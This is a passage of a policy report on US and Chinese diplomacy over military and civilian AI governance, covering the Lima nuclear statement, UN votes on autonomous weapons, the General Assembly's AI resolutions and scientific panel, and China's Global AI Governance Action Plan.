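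Armed forces are already interested in AI for this kind of supporting work. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, uses the common term "decision support systems" for AI that helps with planning and intelligence analysis. It says that reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine have made military AI a pressing matter. In October 2024 Anthony Cotton, then the general commanding American nuclear forces, said AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. His plans would not have conflicted with what Biden affirmed a month later.

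The statement doesn't define "control" either. It could mean that a person must give the order, or only that a person could stop a launch that a machine had begun. A leader might even order a system in advance to fire back if it detects explosions in the capital, and then claim that a human made the decision years ago. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, pointed out that a more formal agreement would need to settle details such as what autonomy means.

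Compliance would be very difficult to verify even with better definitions, because the role AI plays in a launch depends on software inside a state's most secret systems. Inspectors can count missiles in silos without learning how a government would decide to fire them, but they would need to learn how that decision is made to check for human control.

### Did it cost either side anything?

A year before Lima, Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit" (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). The American record supports his prediction, because the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That promise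 is broader than the Lima sentence because it also covers actions that inform the decision, which include much of what happens before the leader chooses. In October 2024 the White House also barred national security agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions.

These were policies, which a later president could change. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, wanted a law that would keep a human in the loop regardless of what China agreed to, and The Washington Times (2023) reported that four Republican representatives supported their bill. It did not pass in that Congress, but in December 2024 Congress included a milder provision in the annual defence law. The provision, which carries no penalty, made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

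China probably gave up little as well. The Communist Party's top leaders control its nuclear forces and have never shown much interest in sharing that authority with other people, let alone software. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

He had two replies to the criticism that the statement was easy to agree on. He told reporters that the larger, long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field, and that a basic principle would give them somewhere to start. In his 2026 article he added that nothing is low-hanging fruit with the Chinese government, which is sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so China had to differ openly with its partner. He wrote that the sentence took more than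 a year to negotiate, but in the PBS interview a month later he said "nearly a year" and called the statement "relatively low hanging fruit".

Both descriptions can be right, because agreements that require little of either side can still be hard to reach. When the first attempt failed at Woodside, Lawfare attributed the failure partly to reactive devaluation, the tendency to value an offer less when it comes from an adversary. The United States had also already made its own promise, so China would have received nothing new in return for matching it.

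Sullivan's claim that the statement could be a foundation has some support, since the two governments returned to the subject in their November 2026 understanding on military decisions. But they spent about a year on a sentence that required no inspections and no change in what either was doing. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a cap on frontier AI, which would require both and cost their companies a great deal. Sullivan gives reasons to expect harder talks on AI than on nuclear arms: algorithms are harder to count than warheads, the same model can serve both science and war, and competing companies do most of the development in the United States.

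### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States had first tried to get many countries at once to accept similar wording. In February 2023 it published a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a list of good practices that governments could endorse. The first version included human control over nuclear decisions, but the November 2023 version left it out. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, said many governments had welcomed the nuclear passage, but the subject needed much more discussion and she didn't want it to become a "stumbling block" for others. She didn't name the governments that had objected.

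The remaining practices mostly concern competent management. States should review new weapons for legality, train the people who use military AI, test systems throughout their life, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and prohibits no weapon, so a government that endorsed it could still build any military AI it liked, provided it did so carefully. This suited the United States, which had a technical lead. More than fifty states endorsed the declaration, but China, which had less reason to endorse rules written by its main rival, did not.

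A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) gives a better comparison, because both the United States and China attended. The Netherlands started the series with South Korea.

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | endorsed | endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | endorsed | attended, did not endorse |
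| A Coruña, February 2026 | principles for military AI | did not endorse | did not endorse |

The Call to Action in The Hague mainly asked governments to keep talking and to develop their own policies. The Seoul text went further and said that states should maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons, language that the United States had removed from its own declaration. China declined to endorse the Seoul text, but two months later in Lima it agreed to the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons.

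A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. He said he couldn't speak for its decision-making, but that the two sides had now reached an agreement they didn't have at Woodside. The difference in wording probably explains why China accepted the Lima statement but not the Seoul one. The Seoul passage covers systems that inform a decision, such as early warning, while the Lima passage covers only the decision itself. China may have held the same position throughout and waited for a sentence narrow enough to accept. The setting may also have mattered, since a deal with the American president treats China as an equal, whereas in Seoul it would have been joining a text that US allies had drafted.

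The United States refused to accept the final text at A Coruña, a clear step back from its position in 2023 and 2024. About 85 countries attended and only 35 accepted the text, a set of roughly twenty voluntary principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, already required commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so the substance of the principles can't have been the main difficulty. Two weeks later, Kratsios told delegates in New Delhi that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, and the refusal at A Coruña probably had the same cause.

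### Votes on AI in nuclear command

In the autumn of 2025, the UN General Assembly considered AI and nuclear command. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, votes on draft resolutions in October and November. The full Assembly usually votes again in December, so a resolution often has two vote counts.

On 6 November 2025 the committee approved a resolution on the risks of putting AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. It also approved a broader resolution on military AI and international security, by 166 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In the first vote on the broader resolution a year earlier, when Biden was president, only Russia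 and North Korea opposed it.

The full Assembly adopted the nuclear resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. So neither the United States nor China voted for a UN text on human control, a principle both had affirmed in Lima a year earlier.

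That was not necessarily a retreat, because the resolution asked for more than the Lima sentence did. It deals with human control and oversight of the whole command system, including the warning and communications links that the Lima sentence does not cover. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also begins by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, a statement that would trouble any nuclear power. France or China could agree with everything it says about AI and still withhold support because of that line. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from an Indian think tank, describes the main division as one between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The vote is good evidence that nuclear powers don't want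 other countries setting rules for their command systems, but weaker evidence about what they would accept from each other.

### Autonomous weapons and China's narrow ban

The UN's longest-running debate about military AI concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a legally binding instrument by 2026. The General Assembly has since voted every year on a resolution meant to advance talks. These are the First Committee's vote counts.

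| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | for | abstained |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | did not oppose | did not oppose |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | against | abstained |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | against | abstained |

The resolutions became more demanding over time. The 2023 resolution asked Guterres to collect governments' views. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that in December 2024 the Assembly arranged informal talks in New York for 2025. The 2026 text urged states to negotiate rules. According to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it on 29 October. The newspaper attributes the vote to the General Assembly, though the date fits the First Committee's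 voting period. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, also puts the number of supporters at 163.

US policy changed less between Biden and Trump than US votes did. Biden's diplomats voted for a resolution that asked for a report, but they never supported a treaty. The main change under Trump was that the US was no longer willing to vote for a process it didn't want to succeed. Successive administrations have argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and that a voluntary code would be enough. The Pentagon's directive requires human judgement and extra review, but doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. In early October 2026 Washington proposed a five-year process to produce a non-binding text, Excélsior reported.

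China's position is harder to pin down. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva said it wanted a short new protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. That made China the only major military power to support a ban, and advocates of a treaty still cite it. But the proposal covered only use, so states could develop and build such weapons. China also published a paper that week listing the characteristics it thought a lethal autonomous weapon should have:

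- It carries enough force to kill.
- It works without any human intervention or control through the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics in the Chinese definition, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. Most people would call a drone autonomous if it circled a battlefield, recognised tanks and destroyed them without human approval. But the ban would not cover that drone, because it attacks only tanks. It would also be exempt if its operator could recall it. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would already be illegal, because the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks.

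In a 2022 paper, China kept these characteristics but made its approach more explicit by dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones. The acceptable ones may have a high degree of autonomy as long as people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the law of war. The distinction is principled, and many other governments also want to ban some systems and regulate the rest. The problem is that China's criteria would permit nearly every autonomous weapon now in development.

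China says it would support a legally binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations quoted in Excélsior, considers this wording deliberately ambiguous. This position lets Beijing present itself as more open to a treaty than Washington, avoid voting against a popular resolution, and continue developing its own systems. China has also long preferred to keep the subject in Geneva, where it has a veto.

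#### Geneva, 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, including the United States and China, that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' positions, reported in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that by September 2026 more than 70 states thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations.

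On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group works by consensus, so neither the United States nor China can have blocked the definition. It was probably easier to accept because it didn't yet prohibit anything.

The parties then met for a week in November to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit machines killing without human control, but did not succeed. On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Activists accused Russia and the United States of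 blocking stronger language. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributed the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as Russia and the United States, and noted that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

Three days later Guterres told the Security Council that only human beings must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and repeated his call for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His deadline for that instrument is the end of the year, when his term also ends. The Geneva compromise doesn't require either government to change its position before 2028, so the United States can keep arguing for a voluntary text while China waits for the right conditions.

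## The UN General Assembly resolutions on AI and the scientific panel

The UN deals with military AI mainly through its disarmament work, and the General Assembly has handled civilian AI separately. In March 2024 the United States put forward the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two states to vote against appointing a panel of scientists to study the technology.

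### What a resolution obliges states to do

General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, so a government can vote for one and ignore it without breaching any obligation. The main exception is the running of the UN itself, where the Assembly sets the budget that members must pay and can create new bodies and appoint people to them. The Security Council can order states to act, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

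The verb in a paragraph of a resolution usually shows whether the paragraph gives advice or requires action. For example, the Assembly is giving advice when it "encourages" states to test AI systems, but if it "decides" to hold a conference, UN staff have to organise one.

The Assembly can also help make a treaty. In 1996 it adopted the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but each state still had to ratify it. The United States and China both signed that year, and neither has ratified it. A treaty capping AI could also be adopted by the Assembly and then stall at ratification.

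### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted the American resolution, 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The Assembly's draft of 11 March, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), does not list China among its 55 sponsors. By the time of adoption, more than 120 other states had backed the resolution, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, and China was one of them. China's own resolution, 78/311, followed on 1 July, and the United States co-sponsored it.

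| | 78/265, March 2024 | 78/311, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Main aim | safe AI that helps development | help for poorer countries to build and use AI |
| Testing before release | encouraged | no recommendation |
| AI that endangers human rights | states should stop using it | no recommendation |
| Military AI | excluded | excluded |
| Limit on development | none | none |
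| Adoption | without a vote | without a vote |

Paragraph 5 of the American resolution comes closest to a restriction. It calls on states to refrain from or cease using AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law, or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. This limit is advisory and applies to the use of AI systems. A government that followed it might drop software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, if the predictions were biased and nobody could explain them, but it could still train larger models.

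Paragraph 6 contains most of the safety measures. The Assembly encourages states to promote testing for risks before deployment, ways for outsiders to report faults and incidents, and investment in physical and digital security. The clause on sharing information about benefits and risks mentions "advanced" AI systems, the only reference to anything like frontier AI. States are to do all this "where appropriate" and under their own approaches to regulation.

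The preamble lists more ordinary dangers than those the two governments had acknowledged at Bletchley four months earlier. They include discrimination, loss of privacy, false information, accidents and malicious actors, but not catastrophic harm or loss of human control. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, Biden's ambassador to the UN, spoke of "existential, universal challenges" when she introduced the resolution. She doesn't seem to have meant human extinction, since the example SC Media quoted from her speech was deepfakes, which could undercut political debate.

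China's UN General Assembly resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is almost entirely about helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions, which the UN calls capacity-building. According to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), China's representative stressed that developing countries were not getting the full benefit of AI. The Assembly encourages richer states to offer training, joint research laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so no company is forced to share anything.

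In paragraph 6 of that resolution, the Assembly also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Chinese diplomats could cite this phrase against American export controls on advanced chips. The United States was in a weak position to object to the phrase because it had already used it in its own resolution.

China's diplomats usually ask for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. But the states that adopted resolution 78/311 supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation, a much narrower subject that it already works on.

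Both resolutions are addressed to all 193 members. Neither has a threshold, a way to check compliance, or an exit clause. The only follow-up in China's resolution is a request that the Secretary-General report on the difficulties developing countries face.

Excluding military AI let governments agree on general principles without arguing about weapons, and it had few drawbacks because the principles were so general. But the same exclusion would seriously weaken a cap on training compute. If the cap barred only companies from training models above 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, a defence ministry could still train them.

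Each government chose to co-sponsor the other's resolution, which is better evidence of support than not objecting when a resolution is adopted by consensus. The co-sponsorships show that the two governments could agree on wording about AI when it required very little of them. They did so in the same months that their only formal talks on AI, in Geneva, ended without a decision.

### The Global Digital Compact and two new bodies

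On 22 September 2024, world leaders in New York adopted the Pact for the Future, a long statement of aims for the UN. In its annex on technology, the Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on AI governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Biden administration and China both joined the consensus.

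The ideas came largely from an advisory body that António Guterres set up in 2023. Its experts had also considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules. They didn't recommend one, though they thought it might become necessary if the risks grew.

Diplomats took eleven months to settle the details. The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025, seven months after Trump returned to office. The United States could have forced a vote, as it did at the same meeting on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It was the only state to oppose that text. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, mentions no American objection to the AI resolution.

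The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus shorter briefs on particular themes.

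"Non-prescriptive" means the panel can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. It could report, for example, that methods for controlling AI systems are falling behind the systems' abilities, but recommending a cap on training compute would probably exceed its mandate. The panel also works from existing research and has no right to demand a developer's records or inspect a data centre, so it couldn't verify a cap if governments agreed on one.

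The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Participants share experience on subjects such as safety, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Two ambassadors then write a summary, which the governments don't have to agree on.

The Dialogue comes closest to negotiation in 2027, when that year's co-chairs are to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, during which the Assembly can also decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the scientific panel. Common understandings on priorities would still fall far short of rules, which neither body has the power to make.

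The final resolution expressly limits the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI, whereas an earlier negotiating draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), opened by describing the Compact's commitments as non-military.

#### Two speeches in September 2025

The Dialogue formally launched in New York on 25 September 2025. The United States had allowed the resolution to pass a month earlier. But according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, it opposed the Dialogue at a Security Council debate the day before the launch. Michael Kratsios told the UN that week that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported.

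China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, was much warmer. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), he called the two bodies important platforms and a significant step forward. He supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, with the goal of "gradually building" a framework and standards that most countries could accept. He also wanted governments to avoid overstretching the concept of national security, probably a reference to American chip controls, although he named no country, and to stop AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony".

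His first principle was that all countries, whatever their size or wealth, have a right to develop AI. He didn't say whether that right has an upper limit.

### The vote of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly met to appoint the panel. Guterres had put forward 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies. The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

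The American representative expressed a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted", according to the meeting summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She called both the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

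The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identified her as Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, and quoted her as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate." She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent way" and said that Washington would rather work with like-minded countries.

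Some of this is hard to reconcile with the resolution. The panel can't regulate or dictate anything, and its members can't recommend policies. The rule on nationality also limits any one government's influence. The list included two Chinese experts, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, and two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer.

The worry about where the panel might lead is more reasonable, and it may also explain the refusal to sign in Paris. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, an earlier UN-backed scientific body, also avoids telling governments what to do. Its first report, published in 1990, helped make the case for the climate treaty that governments signed two years later. But the Assembly was not considering any limit on AI in February.

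Some states that voted yes also sympathized with the complaint about transparency. Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, over his links to Russian state institutions.

Spain and Costa Rica co-facilitated the negotiations on 79/325, and Spain's representative spoke for both after the vote. He argued that AI makes countries depend on each other in a way that "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". He then quoted his prime minister as saying that AI may be unstoppable but "cannot be ungovernable". In the United Nations summary he doesn't answer the charge of overreach directly, but his argument implies that the UN is doing work that governments can't do separately.

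China voted in favour, giving reasons to do with fairness and access. Its representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries with which China negotiates at the UN, had already expressed regret over the call for a vote. Like China's signature in Paris, the vote shows that Beijing wants the UN involved in AI, but it shows very little about whether Beijing would accept limits on Chinese companies.

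### Geneva, July 2026

The first full Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told delegates that 193 nations were taking part, while the co-chairs reported delegations from 163 countries in their summary, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

The United States took part in the Dialogue, although Lovelace had called it an overreach five months before. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes US participation as working-level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office that Kratsios runs, emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. More than 60 ministers attended, so sending an adviser was a fairly clear sign that Washington expected little from the meeting.

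China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he repeated the calls for the UN to be the main channel and for a focus on capacity-building. He also defined digital sovereignty as countries' right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". This is partly a sales argument, since many of those countries are choosing between American and Chinese models.

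Guterres asked for more than either government offered, but even he didn't ask for a cap. He called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). Such a baseline would probably be a minimum safety standard for every developer. Like the thresholds discussed in Seoul, it would let a company build more capable models as long as the models met the standard.

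Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments seem more worried about being left out of the technology than about how powerful it may become. So the United States and China were not blocking many states that wanted strict limits on frontier AI.

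#### The panel's first report

The panel elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, who presented its preliminary report in Geneva. UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes the panel's warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". The words "on its own" concern loss of control, a danger that the Assembly had left out of both its 2024 resolutions. The panel's warning brought that danger into the UN's civilian process.

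The report also gives figures relevant to a cap. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel argues that governments need scientific evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

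On those figures, the United States and China have jurisdiction over about nine-tenths of the largest machines. They could make a compute cap work mostly by themselves, at least at first, but a cap adopted by the other 191 UN members would not work without them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) similarly concludes that the Geneva process cannot impose binding constraints on either country. It says the process will probably be most useful to other countries, for example by providing shared terms and compatible ways of reporting incidents.

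Bengio and Ressa chose not to make policy recommendations. They argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence, and their mandate hardly allowed making any. The panel is now preparing briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing governance instruments work.

In the autumn of 2026, calls to slow AI down reached the Security Council, and the Assembly's disarmament committee voted again on autonomous weapons. The civilian process continues with the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

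### How the American position changed

The main change between 2024 and 2026 was in the American view of whether the UN should deal with AI governance at all. In 2024 Biden's diplomats wrote of the "urgency of achieving global consensus" on safe AI and acknowledged that the UN "uniquely contributes" to reaching it. In 2026 Trump's diplomats told the General Assembly that it was exceeding its powers by appointing scientists to write reports.

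It happened in stages. The administration let resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025, for reasons that are unclear. Officials may have considered a non-prescriptive panel harmless, or may not yet have decided how hard to fight the UN process. By February they also had a specific list of names to object to.

American policy on limits changed much less. The 2024 resolution let each country regulate in its own way, treated AI mainly as an opportunity and recommended no ceiling on capability or compute. Trump's officials could have accepted much of it, though probably not the paragraph on gender and racial equality. Biden's officials wanted international safety standards, which could have slowed some releases, but they never asked the Assembly to stop anyone from building more capable systems.

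The new position still allowed for some agreements outside the UN. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he was open to closer international work on some technology and cyber issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms,'* (2026). He was describing talks with allies about specific threats to national security, so his remarks are weak evidence of openness to a deal with China.

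China's position hardly changed over the same period. It supported all of these resolutions and asked each time for development, sovereignty and a larger role for the UN. Neither China nor the United States proposed a cap in the Assembly or at the Dialogue. A cap set near the frontier would be largely compatible with the right to develop AI that Ma asserted, since almost no developing country has the chips to reach it. China would have the most to lose from such a cap after the United States.

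## China's Global AI Governance Action Plan

China has to negotiate its wording with other governments at the UN, but it had more freedom in three documents of its own: the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. In July 2026 it also led 28 other countries in signing a treaty to set up an AI organisation in Shanghai. These texts are good evidence of what Beijing wants other countries to do about AI. They mostly call for developing more AI and sharing it more widely, and none limits how capable a model may become.

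### The Initiative of October 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to Secretary-General António Guterres with a covering letter, which is among the UN's documents.

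The Biden administration had tightened its controls on AI chip exports to China the day before Xi's speech. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) doesn't name the United States, but parts of it look like an answer to such controls. It opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It also claims an equal right to develop and use AI for every country, whatever its size, strength or social system.

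The Initiative also contains the broadest statement on human control in any of these texts. Organisations that research and develop AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. This provision covers all AI and applies while developers are still building a system, whereas the sentence Xi and Biden agreed on in Lima a year later covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

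Taken literally, the clause would rule out superintelligence until somebody knew how to control it, which is close to what many supporters of a cap want. But a single clause is weak evidence that China meant this, especially when it appears in a list with explainable systems and accurate data. China didn't say how to test for control, so a company could claim that any model with an off switch is under human control. It also didn't say what a developer should do if a model failed a test.

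China also supported talks at the UN on "an international institution to govern AI", which would coordinate work on development, security and governance. That was fairly ambitious in 2023, when the UN had no body for AI. China didn't specify whether the institution should have any power over developers.

### The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024

The Chinese government hosts a World AI Conference in Shanghai each July. It issued the Shanghai Declaration at the 2024 conference, which opened on 4 July, three days after the UN adopted China's resolution on capacity-building. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, described the declaration as a way to extend the Initiative and put its principles into practice.

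The published text of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) is worded like an agreement, with many phrases such as "we agree" and "we decide", but it names no signatories. It therefore isn't evidence that any foreign government accepted the declaration, and is best read as a statement by the host.

Its section on safety begins with data security and privacy, then covers hacking, disinformation, and the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. China recognised "the need to strengthen regulation" and encouraged countries to test AI systems according to their level of risk, though each country would write its own laws "in light of their national conditions". The section does not mention catastrophic harm, a risk China had acknowledged at Bletchley eight months earlier.

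The declaration's line on human control is also narrower than the Initiative's. It mentions "human decision-making and supervision" only as the basis for using AI to prevent AI risks. For example, a program could look for fake videos and pass them to a person, who decides whether to remove them. Unlike the Initiative's line, it doesn't require developers to keep every system under control.

### The thirteen points of the Action Plan

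China published the Action Plan at the next Shanghai conference, on 26 July 2025. The American National Standards Institute noted in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) that the White House had released its own AI Action Plan a few days earlier. The full text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has thirteen points, nine of them mainly about development and access.

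| Subject | Points | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Development and access | 1–7, 9 and 12 | faster adoption, more data centres, shared data, open-source software, help for poorer countries |
| Standards | 8 | common technical standards through existing international bodies |
| Safety | 10 | risk assessment, testing, emergency response, data security |
| Institutions | 11 and 13 | support for the UN's new AI bodies, and forums for companies and researchers |

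The first three points call for faster adoption of AI, "bold experimentation and exploration", and the use of AI in fields from farming and health care to self-driving cars. In point 4, China asks countries to speed up construction of power supplies, networks, computing power and data centres, and to help the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) get real access to AI.

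Point 4 also includes a "unified computing power standard system", probably intended to help data centres work together. Such a standard could also be useful to inspectors enforcing a cap on training compute, who would need an agreed way to measure it, but nothing in the plan suggests that purpose.

Point 5 promotes open-source AI, which would make a cap harder to enforce. Once a company has published a model's parameters, anyone with enough chips can copy the model and train it further, and no government can recall it. China wants safety guidelines for open-source communities but doesn't suggest that some models are too dangerous to publish. It asks for an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology, which lets each government hold back what it considers sensitive.

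In point 6, China proposes exploring a global platform for data sharing, and in point 7 it calls for efficiency standards for the electricity and water that AI consumes. In point 9 it asks public services to lead in using AI and to assess the safety of their systems regularly. Point 12 lists ways to help developing countries, including joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets. It also mentions platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, so that a model tested in one country might not need the same test in another.

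Point 8 supports standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Industry would help write standards faster in areas such as security and ethics. Such standards are usually voluntary unless a government or buyer requires them.

#### The point on safety

In Point 10, which takes up about a tenth of the text, China calls for "timely risk assessment", a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, and emergency responses. It wants more research and secure development standards to make AI safer and easier to interpret. It also wants AI services to be traceable, which would help investigators identify anyone who misuses them.

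"Categorized and tiered management approaches" is the most promising phrase for anyone who wants a limit. Under such a system, riskier AI faces stricter rules, and governments could create a cap by forbidding developers to build anything in the top tier. But China only wants to "explore" the idea, and doesn't say what would put a system in a tier or what rules would apply there. Tiers can also depend on how AI is used. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans some kinds of social scoring, however simple the software behind them.

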